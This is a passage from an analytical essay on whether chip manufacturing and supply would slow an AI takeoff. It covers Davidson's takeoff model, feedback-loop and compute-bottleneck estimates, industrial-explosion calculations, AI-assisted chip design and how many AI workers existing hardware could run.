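Software here means how efficient the algorithms are. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of those tasks, though he found anything from ten to 100 million times plausible. The length of takeoff is roughly the size of this gap divided by the speed at which effective compute grows.

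Manufacturing affects two of the three factors. Better chips give more computing per dollar, and more factories let developers spend more before they run out of chips to buy. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses that the number of chips would grow by about 25% a year once companies and governments recognized AI's value. Davidson averaged three comparisons to get this figure: the time it takes to build a fab, TSMC's past growth, and the growth of munitions production in the Second World War. Davidson would be surprised by growth above about 50%. TSMC's revenue is already growing almost that fast, partly because of higher prices.

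Developers can also enlarge a training run without new chips by using a larger share of existing ones. Davidson thinks one run could use at most about 10% of the world's computing power. In one scenario, a single company buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a model with 100 times as much computation as any before it.

| Version of the model | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with people doing all the research | 8 years |
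| Full model, with people doing all the research | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI automating part of the research | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 years |
| The same, if AGI needs far less computation to train | 1.7 years |

Automation makes such a difference because it builds on itself. If AI takes over half of the tasks in chip or software research, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. The uncertainty is still wide, with takeoff lasting less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the main runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. AI has improved so quickly since 2023 that the last row of the table probably deserves more weight than Davidson gave it.

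In the blog post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives personal odds of about 25% that takeoff lasts less than a year, 50% that it lasts less than three years and 80% that it lasts less than ten. He lists several reasons it could take longer, including that the chip supply chain's complexity makes production hard to expand.

### The hardware adoption delay

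Davidson's model includes a hardware adoption delay, the number of years between a chip design and its commercial release. The best guess is one year. The upper value, 2.5 years, is an estimate of the time it takes to build a fab, and the lower value, zero, is for design improvements that existing production lines can print almost at once.

A delay of zero is too low for any chip made so far, because even Nvidia needed ten months to get Rubin from packaging tape-out to first shipments. A delay of one year is reasonable for an established company using an existing process. But Davidson's one-year figure is an average that includes improvements requiring new fabs, and it looks too short for those. Davidson has conceded that large, sudden gains in hardware could lengthen the delay further, because ASML and other toolmakers might have to build new factories before chipmakers could equip new fabs.

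The delay also ends at commercial release, when the ramp-up is only beginning. The model distinguishes yearly output from the stock of chips already installed, but it has no separate setting for the ramp-up. Davidson expects a new chip to need months or years after release to become a significant part of the stock. Suppose the stock equals two years of output, as Davidson assumes in one estimate, and every factory switches overnight to a chip five times as good. If one unit of computing power is a year's output of the old chip, the world would have 7 units a year later, compared with 3 if the factories had kept making the old chip. That is only about 2.3 times as much, even with an instant ramp-up.

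Research causes another lag, which may be longer than the manufacturing lag. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. But cumulative spending is so large that its growth rate changes slowly. If growth in yearly spending rose from 5% to 17% a year, cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth. AI systems doing chip research could shorten this lag considerably by adding a lot of research at once.

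Some of the model's results seem too fast for real factories. Davidson reports that in the median run, one year before full automation, computing per dollar is doubling every 0.3 years, or about every four months. If this describes chips on sale, manufacturers would have to ramp up a product twice as good every four months, while Nvidia takes a year or two per generation. The model allows this because its delay is fixed, so successive designs can move through the pipeline without slowing each other down. In practice they would need the same engineers, test equipment and production lines. The figure is less strange if it describes designs that have not yet reached the market, which it may.

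The hardware delay is not among the seven inputs that Davidson found mattered most for takeoff speed. The first two are how much computation AGI needs and the size of the 10,000-fold gap, and most of the rest concern research and automation. In the fastest runs, takeoff lasts less than a year, and developers close much of the gap by using a larger share of existing chips for one training run. Davidson agrees that a longer delay would make software more important relative to hardware.

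### Three feedback loops

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so effectively that progress becomes very fast. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, divides the ways AI can improve AI into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, it does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories.

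| Loop | Delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Months to change the factories, then many months to print the chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build fabs | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude |

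Davidson and colleagues give the room for growth in software as 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in their summary but 12 in the body of the paper. The lower figure is probably the intended one, because they reach it by adding 5 orders of magnitude to match the efficiency of human learning and about 7 beyond that, and their combined totals also use 12. The uncertainty is much larger than the difference. The figure for chip production assumes energy captured on Earth, and using all the sun's energy would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

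The chances of acceleration are rough judgements that consider each loop separately and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. Progress accelerates if doubling the input more than doubles the output. Chip production has the best chance because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in the robots is enough for acceleration. Software has the worst chance because the difficulty of improving algorithms might grow faster than AI's ability to improve them.

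The software feedback loop has the shortest delay but is also the least likely to keep accelerating. Forethought describes a gradual scenario in which software and chip research alone are too weak to accelerate progress, which speeds up only once AI can also build factories. Progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace because new fabs take years to build, but it eventually becomes extremely fast. In a bumpier scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows until the chip feedback loops catch up. Manufacturing would set the pace only after those software gains, rather than from the start as in the gradual scenario.

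These delays may not stay fixed, since AI could help to shorten them, for example with robots that build fabs.

### How a delay slows growth that feeds on itself

If AI's output pays for or designs the next round of chips, a manufacturing delay both postpones growth and slows it, because each round has to wait for the one before.

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose that AI's total capacity *x* grows in proportion to the capacity that existed *d* years ago, because improvements designed then are only now coming into use:

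d*x*/d*t* = *a* × *x*(*t* − *d*)

The number *a* measures how strongly AI improves AI. If capacity grows steadily at rate *g*, then *x* = exp(*gt*), and substituting this into the equation gives

*g* = *a* × exp(−*gd*)

The growth rate *g* appears on both sides of the equation because faster growth makes the capacity of *d* years ago a smaller fraction of today's. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by *g*.

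| Delay | Doubling time if *a* = 3 a year | Doubling time if *a* = 30 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 months | 0.3 months |
| 3 months | 4.4 months | 1.3 months |
| 1 year | 7.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 2.5 years | 13 months | 6.6 months |

With Davidson's best guess of a one-year delay, growth is a little over a third as fast as with no delay. The last column shows growth if AI becomes ten times as good at improving AI. Without a delay, growth is then ten times as fast, but with a 2.5-year delay it is only twice as fast. When manufacturing is slow, better AI therefore speeds up growth much less than a shorter delay would.

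The calculation leaves out the fact that improvements get harder to find, which would slow growth in every row. It also assumes that all progress has to wait for the factory to make new chips, which is wrong if software can improve without them.

### Can software improve on a fixed stock of chips?

Davidson's answer depends on the return to software research, meaning the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research done on it doubles. Suppose AI has replaced human researchers, and the available chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, who take a year to double the total research. The next doubling needs twice as much work. If the return is above one, the better software lets the same chips run more than 2,000 researchers, so they finish in less than a year. With a return of 1.2, the second doubling takes about 10 months, and each later one is shorter still. With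 a return of 0.8, it takes about 14 months, and progress slows.

Davidson calculated a return of about 2.5 from data on image recognition, then halved it because researchers would probably improve more slowly at something nobody had done before. The 2025 paper uses 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the true number is above one, software could improve by many orders of magnitude before factories produce a new generation of chips.

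The main objection is that AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so a thousand times as many researchers would soon be waiting for the same computers. Davidson's model allows for this, but there was little evidence on how strong the limit was. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure it from how AI companies had divided their spending between staff and computing.

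They assume that research output *F* depends on research compute *K* and labour *L* through a standard economic formula:

*F* = [*γ* × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If the two have equal weight and labour grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, output rises about 266-fold when σ is 2, not quite twofold when σ is 0.5, and not at all when σ is zero. For any σ below one, fixed compute caps output, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion in software progress would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu think this unlikely, since human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

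Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies reacted by shifting their spending strongly towards computing, the two inputs are good substitutes. For companies that minimise their costs, the formula implies

ln(*K*/*L*) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu fitted it to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 yearly observations, although the years they list for the four companies add up to 25.

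In a second version, the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. As models grow, each of these experiments needs more compute, so the same total compute allows fewer of them.

| Data used | σ for total research compute | σ for large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
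| Different estimate of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The first version suggests that labour can easily replace compute, while the second suggests that it can't replace it at all. (The theory rules out values below zero, but the main estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.) Whitfill and Wu say their checks all gave similar results, but the 0.89 in the last row is below one, so even the first version has a ceiling when prices are calculated that way. The margin of error is large enough that the true value could be slightly above one.

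The data are also weak. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The study clarifies what the disagreement depends on but does little to settle it.

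People who expect software to improve without new chips can reply that good researchers learn a lot from small experiments. Such researchers choose more carefully which ideas to test, and predict how a method will work at full size from a run a thousandth as large. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed skill at these predictions does not affect whether there is an explosion. But if AI kept getting better at them, that would have the same effect as a growing supply of large experiments.

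Sceptics can answer that some methods work in small models but fail in large ones, and nobody can tell which ones without a large training run. They can also point out that algorithms improved during a decade in which companies had more chips every year. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra experiments those chips allowed. If so, the estimated returns to research are too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

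### The models of 2026

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed and asks whether AI progress could still accelerate. In this model, AI can help research by doing a larger share of the tasks or by doing more work per chip on the tasks it already does. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to accelerate. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work. When factories can't supply more chips, only efficiency gains can increase the number of AI researchers.

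For the share of tasks, Tadepalli uses the length of task that AI can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Counting only the part of this growth due to software, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, far above the required value of one. The return for efficiency is much closer to one. Efficiency has grown at a logarithmic rate of 0.92 a year, or a doubling about every nine months, while research staff have grown at 0.86, which gives a return of 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07. Davidson's 2023 model assumed that software had doubled only every 2.5 years, so the newer data favour software more, although they mostly measure the cost of running models and Davidson's figure concerns training.

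Progress accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the simulations only spread the inputs over the range of published evidence. Efficiency accounts for most of the uncertainty attributable to individual inputs. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, progress never accelerated, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains. The other published estimates of the return to software research that Tadepalli lists also fall on both sides of one, with central values including 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

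The model deliberately leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and for training new models. Including it would probably lower the 49%, perhaps by a lot. As an invented example, suppose that experiments and staff contributed equally to past progress, and that compute for experiments grew fourfold a year, or 1.39 in logarithmic terms. Research effort then grew by the average of 1.39 and the 0.86 for staff, or about 1.12, and the return on it was 0.92 / 1.12 ≈ 0.8. With a fixed stock of chips, only the staff half of that effort could keep growing, so the return to compare with one would be half as large, about 0.4. Progress would slow unless the supply of chips grew too.

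Such a slowdown would not necessarily make takeoff long. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies how regulators might slow AI development, but its model also gives a rough idea of how much new chips matter. Gan adopts an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything would take 18 months at full speed. During that time a developer's compute doubles every six months, research speed rises with the square root of compute, and better AI makes research ten times as fast for the same compute.

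Gan's equations can be used to calculate how long the same progress would take with fewer new chips. Leaving aside the effect of better AI, research speed grows with the square root of compute. Added up over the 18 months, this equals about 32 months of research on the original chips.

| Growth in the developer's compute | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 months |
| Doubles every year | About 22 months |
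| None | About 32 months |

If research speed were instead proportional to compute, and the full-speed takeoff still lasted 18 months, a takeoff without new chips would take about 61 months. Both results assume that better AI speeds up research tenfold even when the number of chips is fixed, which sceptics doubt. The AI Futures Project chose the numbers by judgement and did not estimate them from data.

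In an 18-month takeoff, AI could have designed hardly any of the new chips after the takeoff began. With Davidson's one-year delay, a chip design finished on the first day would go on sale with six months left, and production would still have to ramp up. The extra computing power would have to come from chips that people had already designed, made in fabs already running or under construction. A fab that took 2.5 years to build would open a year after the takeoff ended, even if construction started on the first day.

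## Whether advanced AI could speed up chip manufacturing

AI that can do engineers' work might build new fabs faster than people do, or get more chips out of existing ones. Estimates of the effect range from a few percentage points of extra growth a year to a doubling of output every year.

### A Samsung engineer's estimate

*John Coleman's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the lowest estimate. Coleman develops AI models for manufacturing at a Samsung fab in the United States. The chip equipment association SEMI expects capacity for advanced chips to grow by 14% a year. If AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, Coleman expects that growth would rise to between 16.8% and 18.2%. For chips of all kinds, it would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%.

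These figures are less exact than their decimals suggest. Each is the old growth rate multiplied by 1.2 or 1.3, and Coleman calls the increase of 20% to 30% "ultimately a guess", based on personal experience and on how long fabs have taken to expand. Coleman is 70–80% confident about what the bottlenecks are, but much less confident about what AI will be able to do.

One bottleneck is the supply of EUV machines. In Coleman's experience, it takes seven to nine months to assemble one and get it working in a fab. AI could plan ASML's work better, but ASML's suppliers would still have to grind the optics and expand their own factories. Coleman puts ASML's output at about 65 machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is much closer to ASML's reported sales of 40 to 55. This inconsistency hardly affects the estimate, which Coleman did not calculate from the number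 of machines.

Another bottleneck is physical testing. On the most advanced processes, engineers have needed to run test wafers for one to two years to raise the yield. A change at step 50 can cause defects at step 350, and some faults appear only when the fab runs a thousand wafers a day. AI could analyse the results faster, but it couldn't shorten the wait for each batch.

Some chemical and construction steps also take a fixed time. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before slow-developing faults show up.

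Coleman doubts that humanoid robots would change much, because machines already do nearly everything in an advanced fab except maintenance and repair. Perfectly reliable repair robots might raise output by less than 1%. American fabs are short of technicians, but entry-level training takes only 8 to 10 weeks, and AI could help teach people.

These reasons explain why fabs can't expand overnight, but they don't imply a particular growth rate. Demand alone seems to have raised growth more than Coleman expects AI to. TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre capacity was growing by more than 25% a year in July 2026, judging by Wei's reply to an analyst. SEMI's 14% covers more companies and includes 7-nanometre processes, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that the 14% partly reflected how much chipmakers wanted to build. If advanced AI earned a lot of money, it could speed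 up construction by attracting more investment, an effect Coleman's estimate leaves out.

### Robots that build more robots

Growth could be much faster if robots could build the factories and machines that make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note. Such an explosion would speed up all of industry, including the chip production loop in the takeoff models.

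In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better instructions could double what each worker produces, better management could triple what firms produce, and office workers switching to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. They put the combined gain in physical output at about tenfold. Chipmaking would probably gain much less. The threefold gain comes from bringing average firms up to the level of the best, and TSMC, which dominates advanced chipmaking, is already at that level. Extra manual workers would also be of little use in an already automated fab, though they could help build new ones.

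In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly the robots and their factories could double in number. The first estimate is based on American manufacturers, which in 2022 added about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and equipment they used. If manufacturers put all of that value into new buildings and equipment, their total stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI managers could make this two to four times as fast, reducing the doubling time to a year or less.

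The second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, and twice as productively as the average person, does $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But the robots would need new factories, and building one in a few weeks would be extremely expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

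The two results agree only after several rough adjustments, so their agreement is weak evidence. The main text puts the doubling time at roughly a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years". The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

Both methods also average across many kinds of equipment. Davidson and Hadshar warn that if one essential kind is harder to multiply than the rest, it could slow the whole expansion. For advanced chips, the EUV machine is the obvious candidate.

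### Binder's input-output calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates a similar doubling time from much more detailed data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The most recent full set covers 402 industries in 2017. Binder used the tables to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work, companies reinvested everything they made, and there were no other new technologies.

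Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives the mathematics. If *v* is the list of every industry's output and all industries grow at the same rate *g*, then

*v* = *Av* + *Dv* + *gBv*

Here *Av* is the output that industries use up as materials and services, *Dv* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBv* is the new equipment they need to grow. Only one value of *g* gives every industry positive output, and it is the fastest rate at which the whole economy can keep growing.

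With a single industry, the equation reduces to *g* = (1 − *A* − *D*) / *B*. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of equipment, and producing it takes equipment worth 75 cents. The remaining 45 cents can buy enough equipment for another 60 cents of yearly output. So *g* is 0.6 a year, and output doubles in ln 2 / 0.6 years, or about 14 months.

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour almost around the clock, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. The economy's doubling time doesn't depend much on this assumption. If the bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, it would still be only a little over two years at today's factory hours. With the original figures, and allowances for construction time and poorer ores, the doubling time is between nine months and 1.2 years,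 depending on how many hours the factories run. If people consume part of the output, it rises to between 1.2 and 2.2 years.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* adds delays for individual industries. It gives advanced chips a 90-day production cycle, which Binder assumes AI could cut to about a third of that length. Part of this reduction is plausible, since wafers spend some of the cycle waiting for machines, and customers can already pay to have their first wafers rushed. But to avoid queues, a fab has to keep some machines free, so it would need more machines to make the same number of wafers, and those machines are already scarce.

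Binder also leaves out order backlogs and counts only the time it takes to make each piece of equipment. This is reasonable for an economy already settled into rapid growth, which would have enough equipment makers, but much less so for the first few years, when everyone would be ordering from the same suppliers.

The economy would also need time to reach that state, because it now produces too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculates that electricity output, the slowest-growing of the most important industries, would take about four years to double and about two more to double again.

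### Slow first, then fast

In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, Nesov (2026) describes a long wait followed by an industrial explosion. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Nesov expects this to begin between 2028 and 2032 but to go slowly, because current methods can teach AI deep new skills only by training another model, which takes weeks or months.

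Computing power would start to grow more slowly at about the same time. Transistors are no longer shrinking much, the number of EUV machines doesn't double every year, and from about 2032 the retirement of old chips would begin to offset the supply of new ones.

AI would then need two or three years to make robots useful for most work, and industry would need another three to five years to convert to making them on a huge scale. Nesov compares this conversion with the reorganisation of chip production around AI, which has taken five or six years. Industry run by robots would match human industry between 2034 and 2039. If it then doubled every year, it could supply a thousand times as much computing power some time between 2044 and 2050.

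These dates are meant as an upper limit. Nesov gives a 50% chance that takeoff happens by 2032, because somebody could at any time find a much faster way for AI to learn. One reader of the post thought the robots would arrive a few years sooner, since investors have paid for AI data centres long before they were profitable.

Nesov takes the supply of EUV machines more seriously than Binder does, but assumes the yearly doubling without deriving it. Nesov also doesn't explain how robots would learn to make EUV machines so much faster than ASML can.

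### The same growth rates over three and ten years

The estimates differ enormously over a decade but much less over the first few years.

| Growth | Size after 3 years | Size after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 14% a year | 1.5 times | 3.7 times |
| 18.2% a year | 1.7 times | 5.3 times |
| 25% a year | 2 times | 9.3 times |
| Doubles in 4 years, again in 2, then every year | Less than 2 times | 64 times |
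| Doubles every year from the start | 8 times | About 1,000 times |

The fourth row follows Binder's estimate for electricity and then assumes yearly doubling. The economy could grow a thousandfold in ten years only if it skipped this transition. On Nesov's dates, ten years after AI began to improve itself, robot-run industry would be 8 to 16 times as large as human industry had been.

The first three rows are growth rates for advanced chip capacity, while Binder's figures describe the whole economy. If chip capacity grew more slowly than the rest of the economy, Binder could be right about the economy and Coleman about chips.

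Much of the apparent disagreement is about the time horizon. Coleman's guess is for the next two or three years, and in Binder's model, electricity output can't double within the first two years either. Both therefore imply much the same answer about whether AI could enlarge its own chip supply during an 18-month takeoff. But Coleman also applies the guess to the following decade, where the two conflict.

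### Can robots build chipmaking machines?

Coleman's argument against robots is mainly about robots inside fabs, where they have little left to do. An industrial explosion depends on robots outside the fab making lenses, lasers, vacuum chambers and buildings. On this, Coleman says only that suppliers of specialised parts need time to expand. That is true of human suppliers, but the dispute is about how long robots would need.

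As with fabs, a company can offset long assembly times by building more EUV machines at once. But doubling output every year for ten years would raise it from about 50 machines a year to about 50,000, and every supplier of an essential part would have to increase production at the same rate.

Economists have a general version of this objection. In a growth model by Jones and Tonetti, all tasks are essential, so total production stays finite even if output of some tasks is unlimited. The tasks that nobody can speed up are the "weak links" that limit everything else. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but is less convincing for a task like polishing EUV mirrors, which very few people know how to do.

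Binder's data can't settle this question. The tables cover American industry in 2017, two years before the first products with EUV-made chips went on sale, and ASML, which makes the EUV machines, is a Dutch company. When a reader of Part 1 suggested that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, Binder replied that chipmaking is a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that companies can make up for long lead times by building more at once. But Binder accepted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the larger industries in the data.

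An industrial explosion might not need the most advanced chips. Another reader pointed out that production of older chips, which don't require EUV, should be much easier to expand. These chips would need more silicon and electricity for the same work, but Binder found that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing slows growth only moderately. So robots might multiply using older chips while the supply of the best ones grew more slowly. Developers would still be short of the chips they prefer for training the largest models.

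ASML's output would give an early sign of who is right. Coleman would reconsider if AI helped the company raise production from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Doubling production each year would bring it to 260 in that time.

### Test wafers and simulation

Coleman would also reconsider if AI could predict yields without running wafers, but thinks this would require an almost perfect simulation of physics at the nanometre scale. Binder partly agrees and treats the time a fab needs to raise its yield as a physical limit that AI can't remove.

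Even imperfect simulation could help. In the earlier example of five faults that engineers could find only one after another, each round took about 19 weeks. If a simulation had predicted two of the faults before the first wafer entered the fab, the engineers would have saved about 38 weeks. However, faults that nobody has thought of are harder to simulate, and they may cause the longest delays.

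The need for test wafers also depends on what a company is building. If it copies a working fab, most of the learning is already done. TSMC, for example, has brought its Arizona fab close to the defect density of its fabs in Taiwan. Better simulation would therefore do little for a company that only wanted more of the same chips. It would help more with new manufacturing processes and new packages like Blackwell's.

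### AI in chip design and in fabs

AI has made faster progress in chip design, where engineers already rely on simulation. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that AI is cutting the usual design time of 18 to 24 months to less than a year. Its main example is OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, whose nine-month design time the company partly credits to its own models. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described a smaller contribution, according to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026). Engineers gave components they had already optimised to the AI, which found settings that made them considerably smaller and saved weeks. Most of the difference between nine months and the usual time must therefore have other causes.

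Experimental systems have done more of the work by themselves. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) had an AI agent design a complete processor in 12 hours from a 219-word description. The agent produced a layout ready to send to a factory, with about the performance of a cheap Intel processor from 2011. The layout is 70 micrometres on each side, and the main die of a large AI chip has more than 100,000 times that area. The agent also needed very precise instructions, and it may have seen similar public designs in its training data. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described an agent that designed a chip for AI inference in 80 hours. Both projects ended with a layout, so they show that a design can pass software checks, but not that the finished chip would work.

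The three main suppliers of chip design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all now sell AI agents. They make different claims about how independently the agents work, but all of the agents depend on older design tools (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). OpenAI and Synopsys are developing a model that will operate such tools itself (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). Design suits AI in large part because these tools let an agent test a change without waiting for a factory.

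Faster design shortens only the first part of a new chip's path to volume production. Jalapeño's schedule has about two years between tape-out and the bulk of the chip's output. With the same gap, a company that cut its design time from 21 months to nine would reduce the total from 45 months to 33. Even if AI finished the design in a day, the company would still need about two years after tape-out.

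Public measurements from inside fabs are much harder to find, because chipmakers keep their yields secret. Coleman builds AI to help a fab raise its yield and avoid losing large batches of wafers, but gives no figure for how much it has helped. The evidence that AI speeds up manufacturing is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it speeds up chip design.

Better designs can still raise output without any change in the fab. Suppose AI cuts the area of a die by 10%, from 8 to 7.2 square centimetres. About 11% more dies fit on each wafer, and at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield rises from 45% to 49% under the simple yield formula. Together, these produce about 20% more working chips from the same number of wafers.

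## How chip supply limits who can use advanced AI

If chipmakers get 20% more working chips from the same wafers, AI companies can run about 20% more copies of a given model. The number of AIs that can run at once comes from a single division:

AIs running at once = computing power available for inference / computing power each AI needs

More chips raise the first number, and better software or a smaller model lowers the second.

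### How many AIs today's chips can run

The careers charity 80,000 Hours argues in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that existing data centres could do the work of millions of engineers if AI were as good as a mid-level engineer. The number comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" with the abilities of its GPT-5 model.

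Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI could produce each day. It assumed that OpenAI used 44% of its computing power for inference, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI counted only 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which gave roughly 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could produce between 17 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of ChatGPT messages, gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

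The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies nearly 80 million workers. But in software tests by the research group METR, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour. That implies only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The figure of 7 million combines the two methods, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from Epoch AI's figures for a day's work, which differ by a factor of more than 30, while it knew OpenAI's total hardware to within a factor of two. These workers could do only tasks that GPT-5 can do.

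Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar estimate for the hardware that HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 could support. Running day and night on that hardware, the best models of 2026 could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, could work as many hours as 8 billion employees. The choice of model therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 11 to 57. Installed compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, and at that rate it would take two to three and a half years to grow by the same factor.

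These totals assume that every chip runs agents. When Li and Bye estimated revenue, they assumed that only 20% of the computing power would serve paying customers. With that share, the best models would work as many hours as 28 million to 140 million workers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

### When a new chip starts to matter

A better chip raises the number of AIs only as it accumulates in data centres. Suppose that installed compute equals one year's output of the current chip, that factories process the same number of wafers every year, and that nobody retires old chips. A new chip does *k* times as much work per wafer, and its share of production rises evenly from zero to 100% over two years. After *t* years, counting in units of one year's output of the old chip,

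new chips supply *k* × *t*² / 4

old chips supply 1 + *t* − *t*² / 4

The two are equal when

*t* = 2 × (1 + √(*k* + 2)) / (*k* + 1)

The wait is about 1.6 years for a chip three times as good and about 0.8 years for one ten times as good. Repeating the calculation with faster ramp-ups shows how much of the wait is due to manufacturing.

| Work per wafer, compared with the old chip | Overnight switch | One-year ramp-up | Two-year ramp-up |
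|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| 3 times | 4 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| 10 times | 1 month | 6 months | 10 months |

The size of the existing stock matters less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so at the start of that year it equalled about half of the year's output. With a starting stock of that size, the threefold chip would need 16 months, compared with 24 under Davidson's assumption that the stock equals two years' output.

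A threefold gain per wafer would be unusually large, though. A Blackwell GPU counts as 2.5 H100s, but it has two large dies while the H100 has one, so on that measure each wafer gives only about 25% more computing power. When gains are that small, most of the growth has to come from more wafers and more packaging.

If a new chip has ten times the computing power of the old one and takes up the same amount of wafer, the new chips supply half of all computing power when only about one chip in 11 is new. A company that had bought all the new chips would then own as much computing power as everyone else combined.

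### Cheaper AI on the same chips

Meanwhile, each use of AI at a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model. Under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

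The new chip, which is three times as powerful as the old one, takes 19 months to reach half of installed compute. By then, total computing power would be only 50% higher than if manufacturers had kept making the old chip. If the cost of an existing AI capability fell 13-fold per year, it would fall about 60-fold over the same 19 months.

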